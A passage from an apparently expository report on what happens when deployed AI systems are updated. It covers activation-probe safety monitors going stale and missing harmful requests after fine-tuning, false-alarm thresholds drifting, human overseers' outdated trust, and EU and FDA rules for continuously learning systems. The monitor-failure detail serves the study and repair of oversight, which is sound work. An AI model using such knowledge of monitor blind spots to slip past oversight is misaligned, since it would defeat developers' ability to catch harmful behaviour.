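| DISCERN | Accuracy fell by less than the tolerance | None if the versions rarely differ, otherwise only where they do | Widespread changes that leave accuracy the same |
| Slice-wise certification | The score fell by less than the tolerance in every slice | In every slice | Harm to a group that nobody defined as a slice |

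The medical update on Qwen shows why a developer may need more than one of these. It raised accuracy inside and outside its scope, so it would probably pass a test of overall accuracy. But it also changed about one in ten answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Someone who had learned when to rely on the old model's legal answers would have to relearn that for some questions.

### Learning from feedback nobody planned

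Declared regions suit updates that a developer plans, such as a new filing rule. They can also suit an adaptive assistant, which learns from whatever its users happen to correct. The developer can't describe its next update months in advance, but Usama and Qadir require only that the region be declared before training, so the declaration can follow the feedback. If the owner moves an invoice from Delta to "Accounts", the assistant could propose the region "invoices from Delta" and let her widen or narrow it before it learns. It could then run its old and new versions on her stored mail and show her which other messages would move.

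The stored mail must not include messages the assistant is about to learn from, and it may differ from the mail she receives next month. Finding 158 suitable messages would be easy in most inboxes. Asking for a region after each correction would soon become tiresome, so the assistant might collect a week's corrections and ask once.

Owners also usually want a correction to reach similar cases, which a strict limit on leakage would treat as a fault. For personal assistants, the list of changed decisions may be more useful than the certificate. If an update would change the decisions on 30 of an owner's last 1,000 messages, she could check all 30 in about six minutes and see whether each change was right, which neither a leakage rate nor a coverage bar would show.

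The same comparison should work for memory, although Usama and Qadir tested it only on changes to a model's weights. A developer can run the assistant with and without a new note and count the decisions that differ. Al-Tawaha and colleagues made a similar comparison between their email agent and a copy without memory.

Feedback about general quality is the hardest to fit into a region. When OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training, it wanted better answers everywhere, so an honest declaration would have covered nearly all conversations and the certificate would have meant little. A developer could instead declare what must stay the same, though this works only for behaviour that someone thought to protect. For example, Cursor could have specified kinds of request for which Composer should keep editing code, then counted how often a new version asked questions instead.

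## Do monitors and human overseers keep up with updates?

A developer who carefully compares two versions before a release still relies on automated monitors and people to catch what the comparison missed. Both have learned what a problem looks like from earlier versions. A monitor is *stale* if it was built for an earlier version of a model and has become less accurate on the current one. A person's idea of when to trust the assistant can go out of date in a similar way.

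### How an update displaces a monitor

As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An *activation monitor*, or probe, is a small classifier that uses these numbers to recognise something of interest, such as a harmful request. Most such monitors are linear, which means that they calculate a score

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b,$$

where $h(x)$ stands for one layer's activations for request $x$, and the monitor has learned $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. It raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold $T$, which the developer may set so that only 1% of harmless requests trigger it. The monitor costs little to run because the model computes the activations anyway, and it can use information that doesn't appear in the reply.

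The monitor's weights $w$ fit the activations of one version of the model. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the monitor uses the first and ignores the second. Harmless requests produce (0, 0), harmful ones produce (1, 0), and the threshold is 0.5. After an update, harmless requests still produce (0, 0), but harmful ones now produce (0.28, 0.96). The old monitor gives harmful requests a score of 0.28, which is below the threshold, so it misses them all. A new monitor could easily separate the two kinds of request, because they are as far apart as before.

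### Fine-tuning often makes monitors stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. He trained monitors on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. With four monitoring tasks, six layers and five copies of each monitor, this produced 2,520 comparisons. (Some quantized versions of Gemma were not available.)

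Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. He counted a drop of at least 0.05 as large.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources, caused large drops in monitor performance in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA caused them in 43%, and fine-tuning a model that was already quantized caused them in 54%. No monitor fell below an AUC of 0.70 after quantization alone, but about one in seven did after fine-tuning. Duan suggests that quantization is designed to preserve what the model does, whereas fine-tuning can rearrange its activations.

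The monitoring task also mattered. These figures combine all kinds of update:

| What the monitor detects | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 | Median change in AUC | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
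| Requests to refuse | 7.9% | 0% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

A small drop in AUC can accompany a larger drop in detection at the low false-alarm rates that matter. The high-stakes monitor's AUC typically fell by only 0.014, but with false alarms held at 1%, it caught 11.7 percentage points fewer cases. The detection figures at 1% are imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so 1% is only one or two false alarms.

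Two of the seven fine-tuning updates changed how the model handles personal information, which may partly explain why the privacy monitors did worst. But training the model to refuse harmful requests barely affected the monitors for refusals, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily affect the monitor for it.

The 2,520 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only eight combinations of model and task, and largely the same monitors failed under each kind of fine-tuning. This consistency allowed Duan to predict which monitors would fail before testing them on the updated model. For a kind of update not used to build the predictor, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for simple averages. A developer with many monitors could use such a ranking to decide which to recheck first.

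### A realigned monitor may still need a new threshold

Duan repaired stale monitors by *realignment*. He ran the same unlabelled requests through the old and new versions and fitted a map $A$ that turns the new activations, $h'(x)$, back into approximately the old ones. The original monitor then scores $A\,h'(x)$. In the example with two activations, the map would turn (0.28, 0.96) back into (1, 0).

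In a test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a monitor as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. The privacy monitors far exceeded it, returning to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Monitors he retrained on the updated models also regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The information had therefore mostly survived the updates in a different form.

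AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging requests. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies about 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Suppose an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by one standard deviation. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags about 9% of harmless requests.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this kind in 16 public model updates, two of which they tested on a second dataset. In 11 of the 18 tests, the false alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved, yet none of the monitors would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-following version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUC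 fell by less than 0.006.

A later Mistral update had the opposite and more dangerous effect. The monitor raised far fewer false alarms, which a developer might have welcomed, but it caught only 36.5% of harmful requests, down from 73.8%.

Training a model to be safer can make a safety monitor raise more false alarms. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on a safety dataset for just 25 steps, and the monitor's false alarm rate rose to 21 times its target at the worst-affected layer. The same amount of training on general instructions raised the rate to at most 1.6 times the target.

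Realignment alone preserved the AUC in Shire and Kim's tests, but the false alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one common way of fitting the map, and in 13 with another. A developer who follows Duan's advice should therefore reset the threshold after realigning.

The developer can reset the threshold by running a stored set of harmless requests through the updated model and choosing the value that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 stored requests, this brought the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests. The same requests can show whether a reset is necessary. Counting how many of them crossed the old threshold identified 94% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, whereas a check based on Duan's AUC criteria identified 2%.

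The reset controls false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection. After the update that caused the worst rise in false alarms, the reset monitor caught 35.1% of harmful requests, down from 39.6% before. A developer can detect such a loss only with labelled harmful examples, and so should keep some of those too.

### Monitors designed to survive updates

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make monitors less dependent on one version. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each request by how its activations compare with those of the anchors. If $g(x)$ joins the activations from several layers into one list, and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, the monitor uses the angles

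$$R_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right), \qquad i = 1,\dots,k.$$

This gives the same number of values for any model, whatever its size, so a developer can train a monitor on one model and apply it to another.

Bakker and Louizos tested these monitors on two Qwen models before and after fine-tuning the models to refuse harmful requests. On the larger model, ordinary monitors lost 4.8 to 8.1 points of AUC (out of 100), and anchored ones lost at most 1.2. On the smaller model, ordinary monitors lost 8.0 to 9.8 points, and anchored ones lost 3.3 to 4.2.

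It isn't clear why anchoring helps. The researchers mostly kept the anchors' old activations, and recalculating them with the updated model brought no consistent improvement. This counts against the obvious explanation that an update moves requests and anchors together and leaves the angles between them unchanged. Using anchors at a single layer made staleness worse on the larger model, so combining layers seems important.

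Moving a monitor to a different model is riskier. Monitors that predicted whether a maths solution would be correct did little better than chance when moved to GPT-OSS-20B (an AUC of 52 out of 100), while monitors trained on that model reached about 79. A developer who switches models would therefore need labelled examples to check whether the old monitor still works. The tests on updated models measured only AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so even a monitor that transfers well may need a new threshold.

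All three studies used open models that are small by current standards, with at most about nine billion parameters in the update tests. Companies use activation monitors, and Shire and Kim cite research that informed those in Google's Gemini, but the studies don't show how often updates make such monitors less reliable in large commercial models. Customers who reach a model through a company's servers usually can't see its activations or repair such a monitor. As Duan notes, text-only monitors are easier to reuse after an update, but they can't use the model's internal state.

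### A more accurate assistant can lead to worse decisions

People who work with an assistant learn where it tends to fail. The mail assistant's owner may trust it with invoices but check everything it does with contracts. This saves her time as long as the assistant keeps failing in the same places.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes how improving a system can make a user's trust in it misplaced. In its example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital, and she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor trusts the predictions she should now check.

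They tested the idea with an online game in which players inspected 150 objects with the help of an assistant called Marvin. For each object, a player could either accept Marvin's verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the right answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every verdict earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

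An update after 75 objects raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, then until players learned the new pattern of errors, they did worse than those whose Marvin had never improved.

The payments show how costly outdated expectations can be. A player who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails earns $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ cents per object on average. Suppose the new Marvin is wrong about 15% of objects, all of which the old one got right, and the player continues as before. She has the answer computed for the 20% she used to distrust, accepts 65% correctly and accepts 15% wrongly:

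$$0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2 \text{ cents per object.}$$

Her earnings fall by about 94% although the assistant has become more accurate. If she knew about the new errors, she would earn 3.4 cents.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}.$$

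In the calculation above, $C = 0.65/0.80 \approx 0.81$. When the researchers retrained simple classifiers for predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, $C$ was between 0.40 and 0.76, even though every classifier had improved. These were large updates, from 200 training examples to 5,000, so $C$ would probably be higher for routine ones.

A developer can raise the compatibility score by giving more weight in training to examples the old version got right. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. The method also allows the new version to correct old mistakes, whereas the anchoring that Usama and Qadir used tends to preserve them.

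The game probably makes relearning look easier than it is in daily work, because players saw the result of each decision immediately and Marvin's errors followed a simple rule. An assistant's owner may never learn that it filed an important message where she didn't look.

### Do people notice that an assistant has changed?

People do notice some updates, especially well-publicised ones. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of major model releases and found that users treat them as changes to a familiar system that affect trust and emotional attachment as well as capability. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), people with AI companions said their companion talked differently after the GPT-5 update, and one called it "lobotomized". These people talk to their assistants a lot and care about tone, so they are more likely than most to notice a difference.

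People may also change their behaviour when they know that the model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people in chat logs as they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They had settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests, but after the switch their wording varied about as much as that of a typical new user. They had chosen the new model, so the finding may not apply to an owner whose assistant retrains overnight without her knowledge.

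None of these studies measures whether people notice a subtle change in one kind of decision, which is the usual result of learning from feedback. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this difficulty "update opacity". It argues that users who don't understand how a model's reasoning has changed will take longer to correct their expectations, and may make avoidable mistakes in the meantime. The argument is plausible but isn't based on an experiment.

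People may be wary of an AI for only a short time after it makes an obvious mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied people revising estimates after seeing an AI's recommendation. After advice that seemed clearly wrong to them, they revised their next estimate in 10.7% of cases, versus 22.0% otherwise. But much of this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for variation between participants, rounds and recommendations, so the evidence for even a brief loss of trust is mixed.

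### A good record makes people check less

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how people supervise AI agents that sometimes make mistakes without any visible sign. People caught these hidden mistakes more often right after a visible failure, but less often if a correct result came in between. They also checked less when time was short, the stakes seemed low or the generated code was too long to inspect.

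People are most alert right after they see an assistant make a mistake, so an assistant becomes harder to supervise as it improves. If mistakes are independent and visible, an assistant that is wrong 15% of the time makes 15% of its mistakes right after another one. For an assistant that is wrong only 3% of the time, the figure is 3%. An update can then introduce a new kind of mistake when the overseer has little reason to look for one.

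People also use shortcuts to decide whether work is sound. According to the review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time but become riskier after an update.

Showing people a model's answers can help them mainly on questions the model already gets right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. When people saw the model's two best answers, they did much better on the 46 questions it had got right but gained almost nothing on the 76 it had got wrong. People who solved smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern.

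Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can also reduce over-reliance, according to earlier research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises. The mail assistant could do this by hiding its choice of folder until the owner has picked one. Explanations are less dependable because they can make people rely on an AI too much, and they help mainly when checking its answer is much easier than solving the problem alone.

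Too many false alarms cause the opposite problem, where people stop using the tool. A stale threshold can quickly overwhelm reviewers. If an assistant handles 100,000 harmless requests, a rise in the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12% increases the number of false alarms from about 1,000 to about 15,000. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes over 750 hours instead of about 50.

Frequent updates add to overseers' work even when the monitors work well. An owner might spend six minutes checking 30 changed decisions after each update, which at Cursor's pace would add up to more than three hours a week. There seems to be little research on how many such judgements a reviewer can make before their quality suffers. A developer should probably update the assistant only as often as its overseers can check it, or combine several updates into one review.

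### What an overseer needs after an update

An overseer who doesn't know that a model has been updated has no reason to question what she expects of it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer models to other developers. All nine use versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it to newer models. None of the nine gives outsiders enough information to verify that the model they are using is the one in the company's published safety evaluation.

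Abraham and Bucknall recommend that companies disclose an update or repeat their evaluations when the update changes capabilities, measured behaviour or important components. They don't test whether notices help the people who receive them. Too many notices might have the same effect as false alarms, so a personal assistant should probably report changes in its decisions rather than every small adjustment to its weights.

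Examples of changed outputs, such as "Three invoices would now go to Newsletters", are more useful to the mail assistant's owner than a summary such as "improved sorting". Running the old and new versions on the same messages already produces such examples. Bansal and colleagues suggest that explaining how a model has changed could help users relearn its weaknesses, but they did not test this in their game. A developer could adapt the game by showing half the players a few of Marvin's changed verdicts after the update and comparing how quickly the two groups recover.

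**A short list of new cases to judge** has the most evidence behind it. Suggestions of what to check helped people find mistakes in the WYSIWYT/ML user study, and reviewers in Balachandran's audits had less work when they judged only disagreements. But nobody seems to have tested whether such a list helps an owner after an update to her own assistant. The findings on attention suggest putting a clear mistake near the top, but the effect may wear off after one correct decision.

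**Authority to pause or reverse the update.** Overseers who notice a problem can do little about it unless they can pause or reverse the update. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts and later rolled it back, which showed that a company can reverse an update at that scale. But no experiment seems to have compared overseers who have this power with overseers who don't.

Customers have some control if they can stay on a fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of the nine companies they sampled document this option. But a company may still change the model's instructions, safety filters or routing of requests under the same version name. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* recommends keeping established models available during a transition, which would also give customers time to compare old and new answers. To let the owner of a personal assistant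 return to a version she has tested, the developer would have to save earlier copies of the assistant's memory as well as its weights.

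## What do regulators require when a deployed system keeps learning?

The maker of medical software may need an outside review before selling a changed version, while a developer can usually update a mail assistant without one. Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that sorts chest X-rays by urgency and learns whenever a radiologist changes the order. If every update needed a review, the assistant could hardly learn, but without further reviews the version in use might soon have little in common with the one that passed.

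The European Union and the United States both let the maker declare changes in advance. Reviewers assess these changes together with the original product, and later updates that stay within the plan need no new review.

### Which systems the EU rules bind, and from when

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Others, including many medical devices, are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body has to check under EU safety law. Mail assistants, code editors and general chatbots usually belong to neither group, so the rules on reassessing changed systems don't apply to them.

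These duties have not started yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices under the later date. But Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so the earlier date could apply to a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department.

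Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the high-risk duties until they undergo significant design changes, according to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software. It's unclear how much an older assistant can learn before it loses this exemption, because it has never had an assessment under the Act in which its maker could have declared changes.

The requirements for medical devices may also become lighter. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows a new power to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits. The limits could affect the articles on human oversight and feedback loops, but not those on reassessment and monitoring after sale.

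### When an update requires a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually its maker) has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A "substantial modification" makes a new assessment necessary. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if all of these are true:

- It happens after the system has gone on sale or into service.
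- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

An unplanned update that affects neither compliance nor purpose therefore doesn't count, although the provider may need a lot of testing to be sure. *Recital 128*, an explanatory text published by the European Commission, is broader. It treats a system as new after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. Recitals guide how courts read a law but can't override its articles.

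Under Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. A change is therefore not exempt just because it results from learning. A provider who wrote only that the system "will improve from feedback" would have set no limits for checking an update.

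CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) takes a similar view of the exemption, which it says can cover learning from users' feedback provided the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Apple, Microsoft and other members of the think tank gave support or input to the series in which the paper appears.

The paper also describes updates that are hard to classify. An employer might retrain a hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications, slightly shifting its performance between demographic groups. The employer might instead lower the shortlist cut-off in a settings menu the vendor provided, which changes the tool's decisions without retraining. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. How an update is classified depends heavily on what the initial assessment anticipated, so a provider has a reason to describe future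 changes as broadly as the assessors will accept.

In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes to a system require reassessment. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and changes that don't, as EU guidance on medical software already does. It also points out that reassessment doesn't have to start from scratch. Under general EU guidance on product rules, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

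A customer can also trigger the rule. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

### Duties while the system is learning

Article 15 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops, which it defines as biased outputs influencing the system's later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible. In the triage example, the assistant might rank an urgent X-ray low, and a tired radiologist might leave the ranking uncorrected. If the assistant treats the lack of a correction as approval, it learns to rank similar X-rays low. The maker could counter this by asking radiologists to grade the urgency of a random sample of X-rays without seeing the assistant's rankings.

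Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They should be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. A system that meets this requirement may still become harder to oversee after an update, because experience with the older version can mislead people about the new one.

Article 72 also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. The Act defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from the systems' use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The Commission must publish guidance on post-market monitoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

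An example in the CERRE paper shows why monitoring has to extend beyond the updated system. One hospital system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients afterwards and sets its alarm thresholds from that estimate, with looser ones for low-risk patients. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tested with the old estimates and may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, so a new assessment might never take place, and someone would have to notice the problem in use.

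### The American change control plan

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many medical devices before they go on sale, including some that consist only of software. Makers generally have to submit significant changes for review as well. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* with a device, so that the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission.

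The latest guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts. FDA's 2024 version explains them in detail:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether software or people will put them into effect, and whether they will be the same at every hospital.
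- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks chosen in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect each other and what they do in combination.

FDA's guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. The final guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

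Testing under the protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the triage assistant originally recognises 94% of urgent X-rays, and its plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. If each update loses 1 point, the third fails the comparison with the original, so small losses can't keep adding up. The maker then has to record the failure and keep the update out of service, unless it can trace the cause to something unrelated to the plan.

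FDA also recommends that makers tell users that a device has a plan, what each update changed and how the current version performs. It asks makers to consider whether to set criteria for returning to an earlier version. This covers much of what an overseer needs after an update, though the quality of the notice depends on the maker.

The guidance covers "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. FDA is willing to consider plans for this but regards them as more complex, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for automatic updates and discuss them with the agency early. The guidance doesn't say how many authorised devices have a change control plan or whether any of them may learn continuously in use. All its worked examples are hypothetical, and none involves a device that updates itself.

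### One triage assistant under both regimes

Suppose the X-ray assistant is a medical device that needs an outside assessment in the EU and authorisation in the United States. Its plan lets the maker retrain it every three months on new X-rays of the same kind, including ones that radiologists have re-ranked. For testing, three radiologists who can't see the assistant's ranking decide which X-rays were urgent. A new version must raise fewer false alarms than the original, and the share of urgent X-rays it recognises can be at most 2 percentage points lower.

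These are the likely outcomes for several updates once the EU duties apply:

| Update | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining that passes all tests | No new assessment | No new submission |
| Planned retraining after which the assistant recognises 4 points fewer urgent X-rays | Outside the declared limits, so probably a new assessment before release | The maker can't release it under the plan |
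| Testing against radiologists' everyday corrections instead of the panel's verdicts | New assessment if this affects compliance | New submission |
| Automatic retraining every night at each hospital | New assessment if it affects compliance, unless the original documentation covers it | New submission, unless the plan covers it |
| A new function that detects collapsed lungs | Probably a new assessment | New submission |
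| Use on children, if the original purpose covers only adults | New assessment | New submission |

When an assistant learns from corrections, it is tempting to test it against them too, because the hospital collects them every day at no extra cost, whereas a panel of three radiologists is expensive. However, corrections mostly concern X-rays that someone noticed were in the wrong place. Changing the test standard can also require a new submission. In one of FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

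The row on collapsed lungs also follows an FDA example. A maker has software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and trains it to find collapsed lungs on the same images. The new function performs as well as the old one but still needs a new submission, because the plan didn't include it.

Nightly retraining would be difficult to test even if both regulators accepted it in principle. Suppose each hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day, of which 10 are urgent. To estimate a recognition rate of about 94% to within roughly 1 point, the maker needs about 2,000 urgent X-rays:

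$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{2000}} \approx 0.010.$$

One hospital would need 200 days to collect 2,000 new urgent cases, while twenty hospitals together could collect them in ten days. The maker could instead test every night's version on the same stored X-rays, but these would gradually become less representative of current patients, and some versions would pass by luck. For a product like this, it seems more realistic to collect corrections continuously and release a shared update every few months.

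### What applies to general chat assistants

FDA's device rules apply to a chatbot only if it counts as a medical device, for example because its maker intends it for diagnosis. So a company can change a general assistant's weights, memory or instructions without asking FDA.

The EU places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and these have applied since August 2025. A company that builds its own model into its own chatbot must meet them as well as any duties for the chatbot, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. They include keeping the model's technical documentation up to date. But a general chatbot has no initial conformity assessment, so, as CERRE points out, there is no approved version to compare an update with.

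The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to revise a model's safety report if they have reason to think their grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. A major gain in capability could undermine those grounds, but an update that makes a chatbot more flattering might not, because the reports concern large-scale harm.

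A general assistant can become high-risk if someone gives it a new purpose. A company that uses a chatbot's model to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The outcome is less clear when personnel staff use an ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers. It also sees a gap for agents, which might carry out part of a high-risk task that nobody deployed them for.

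The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not "testing in real world conditions". It is not obvious whether this exclusion applies when a company sends a small share of its users' requests to an unreleased model, as in an A/B test. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but general-purpose models seem to have none. Cursor's method makes the question harder, because releasing a version to users is part of how the company trains the next one.

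### Advance approval needs evidence about each update

Advance approval lets makers improve their products without waiting for repeated reviews. It can also make patients safer, because a maker who expects a long review may put off correcting a known weakness. The maker also has to choose its pass marks before seeing the results, so it can't lower them to let a disappointing update pass.

Usama and Qadir object that both regimes assume there is evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the maker declared it would. They know of no earlier method that provides such evidence for language models. Their own medical and legal updates changed many out-of-scope answers with little effect on average accuracy, and so did ten publicly available fine-tuned models.

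The objection is weaker for a narrow device than for a language model with many uses. The FDA expects makers to check performance that an update might unintentionally affect. The X-ray assistant has one task, so a good set of test images can represent most of its work, but no test set of practical size could do that for a general chatbot.

But even a narrow device can pass its tests after an update and still miss cases it used to catch. An update that raises the number of urgent X-rays recognised from 940 to 945 in 1,000 might add 45 new detections and lose 40 that the original made.

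FDA's guidance contains a partial remedy. FDA asks makers to consider whether they will rerun stored patient data on an updated model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. For the triage assistant, this would reveal the 40 newly missed X-rays. But FDA does not require the comparison, and neither regime requires makers to declare a region of permitted change and measure any change outside it. Regulators could reasonably require the comparison on stored data for any plan that allows automatic updates, because no person reviews those updates before they reach patients.
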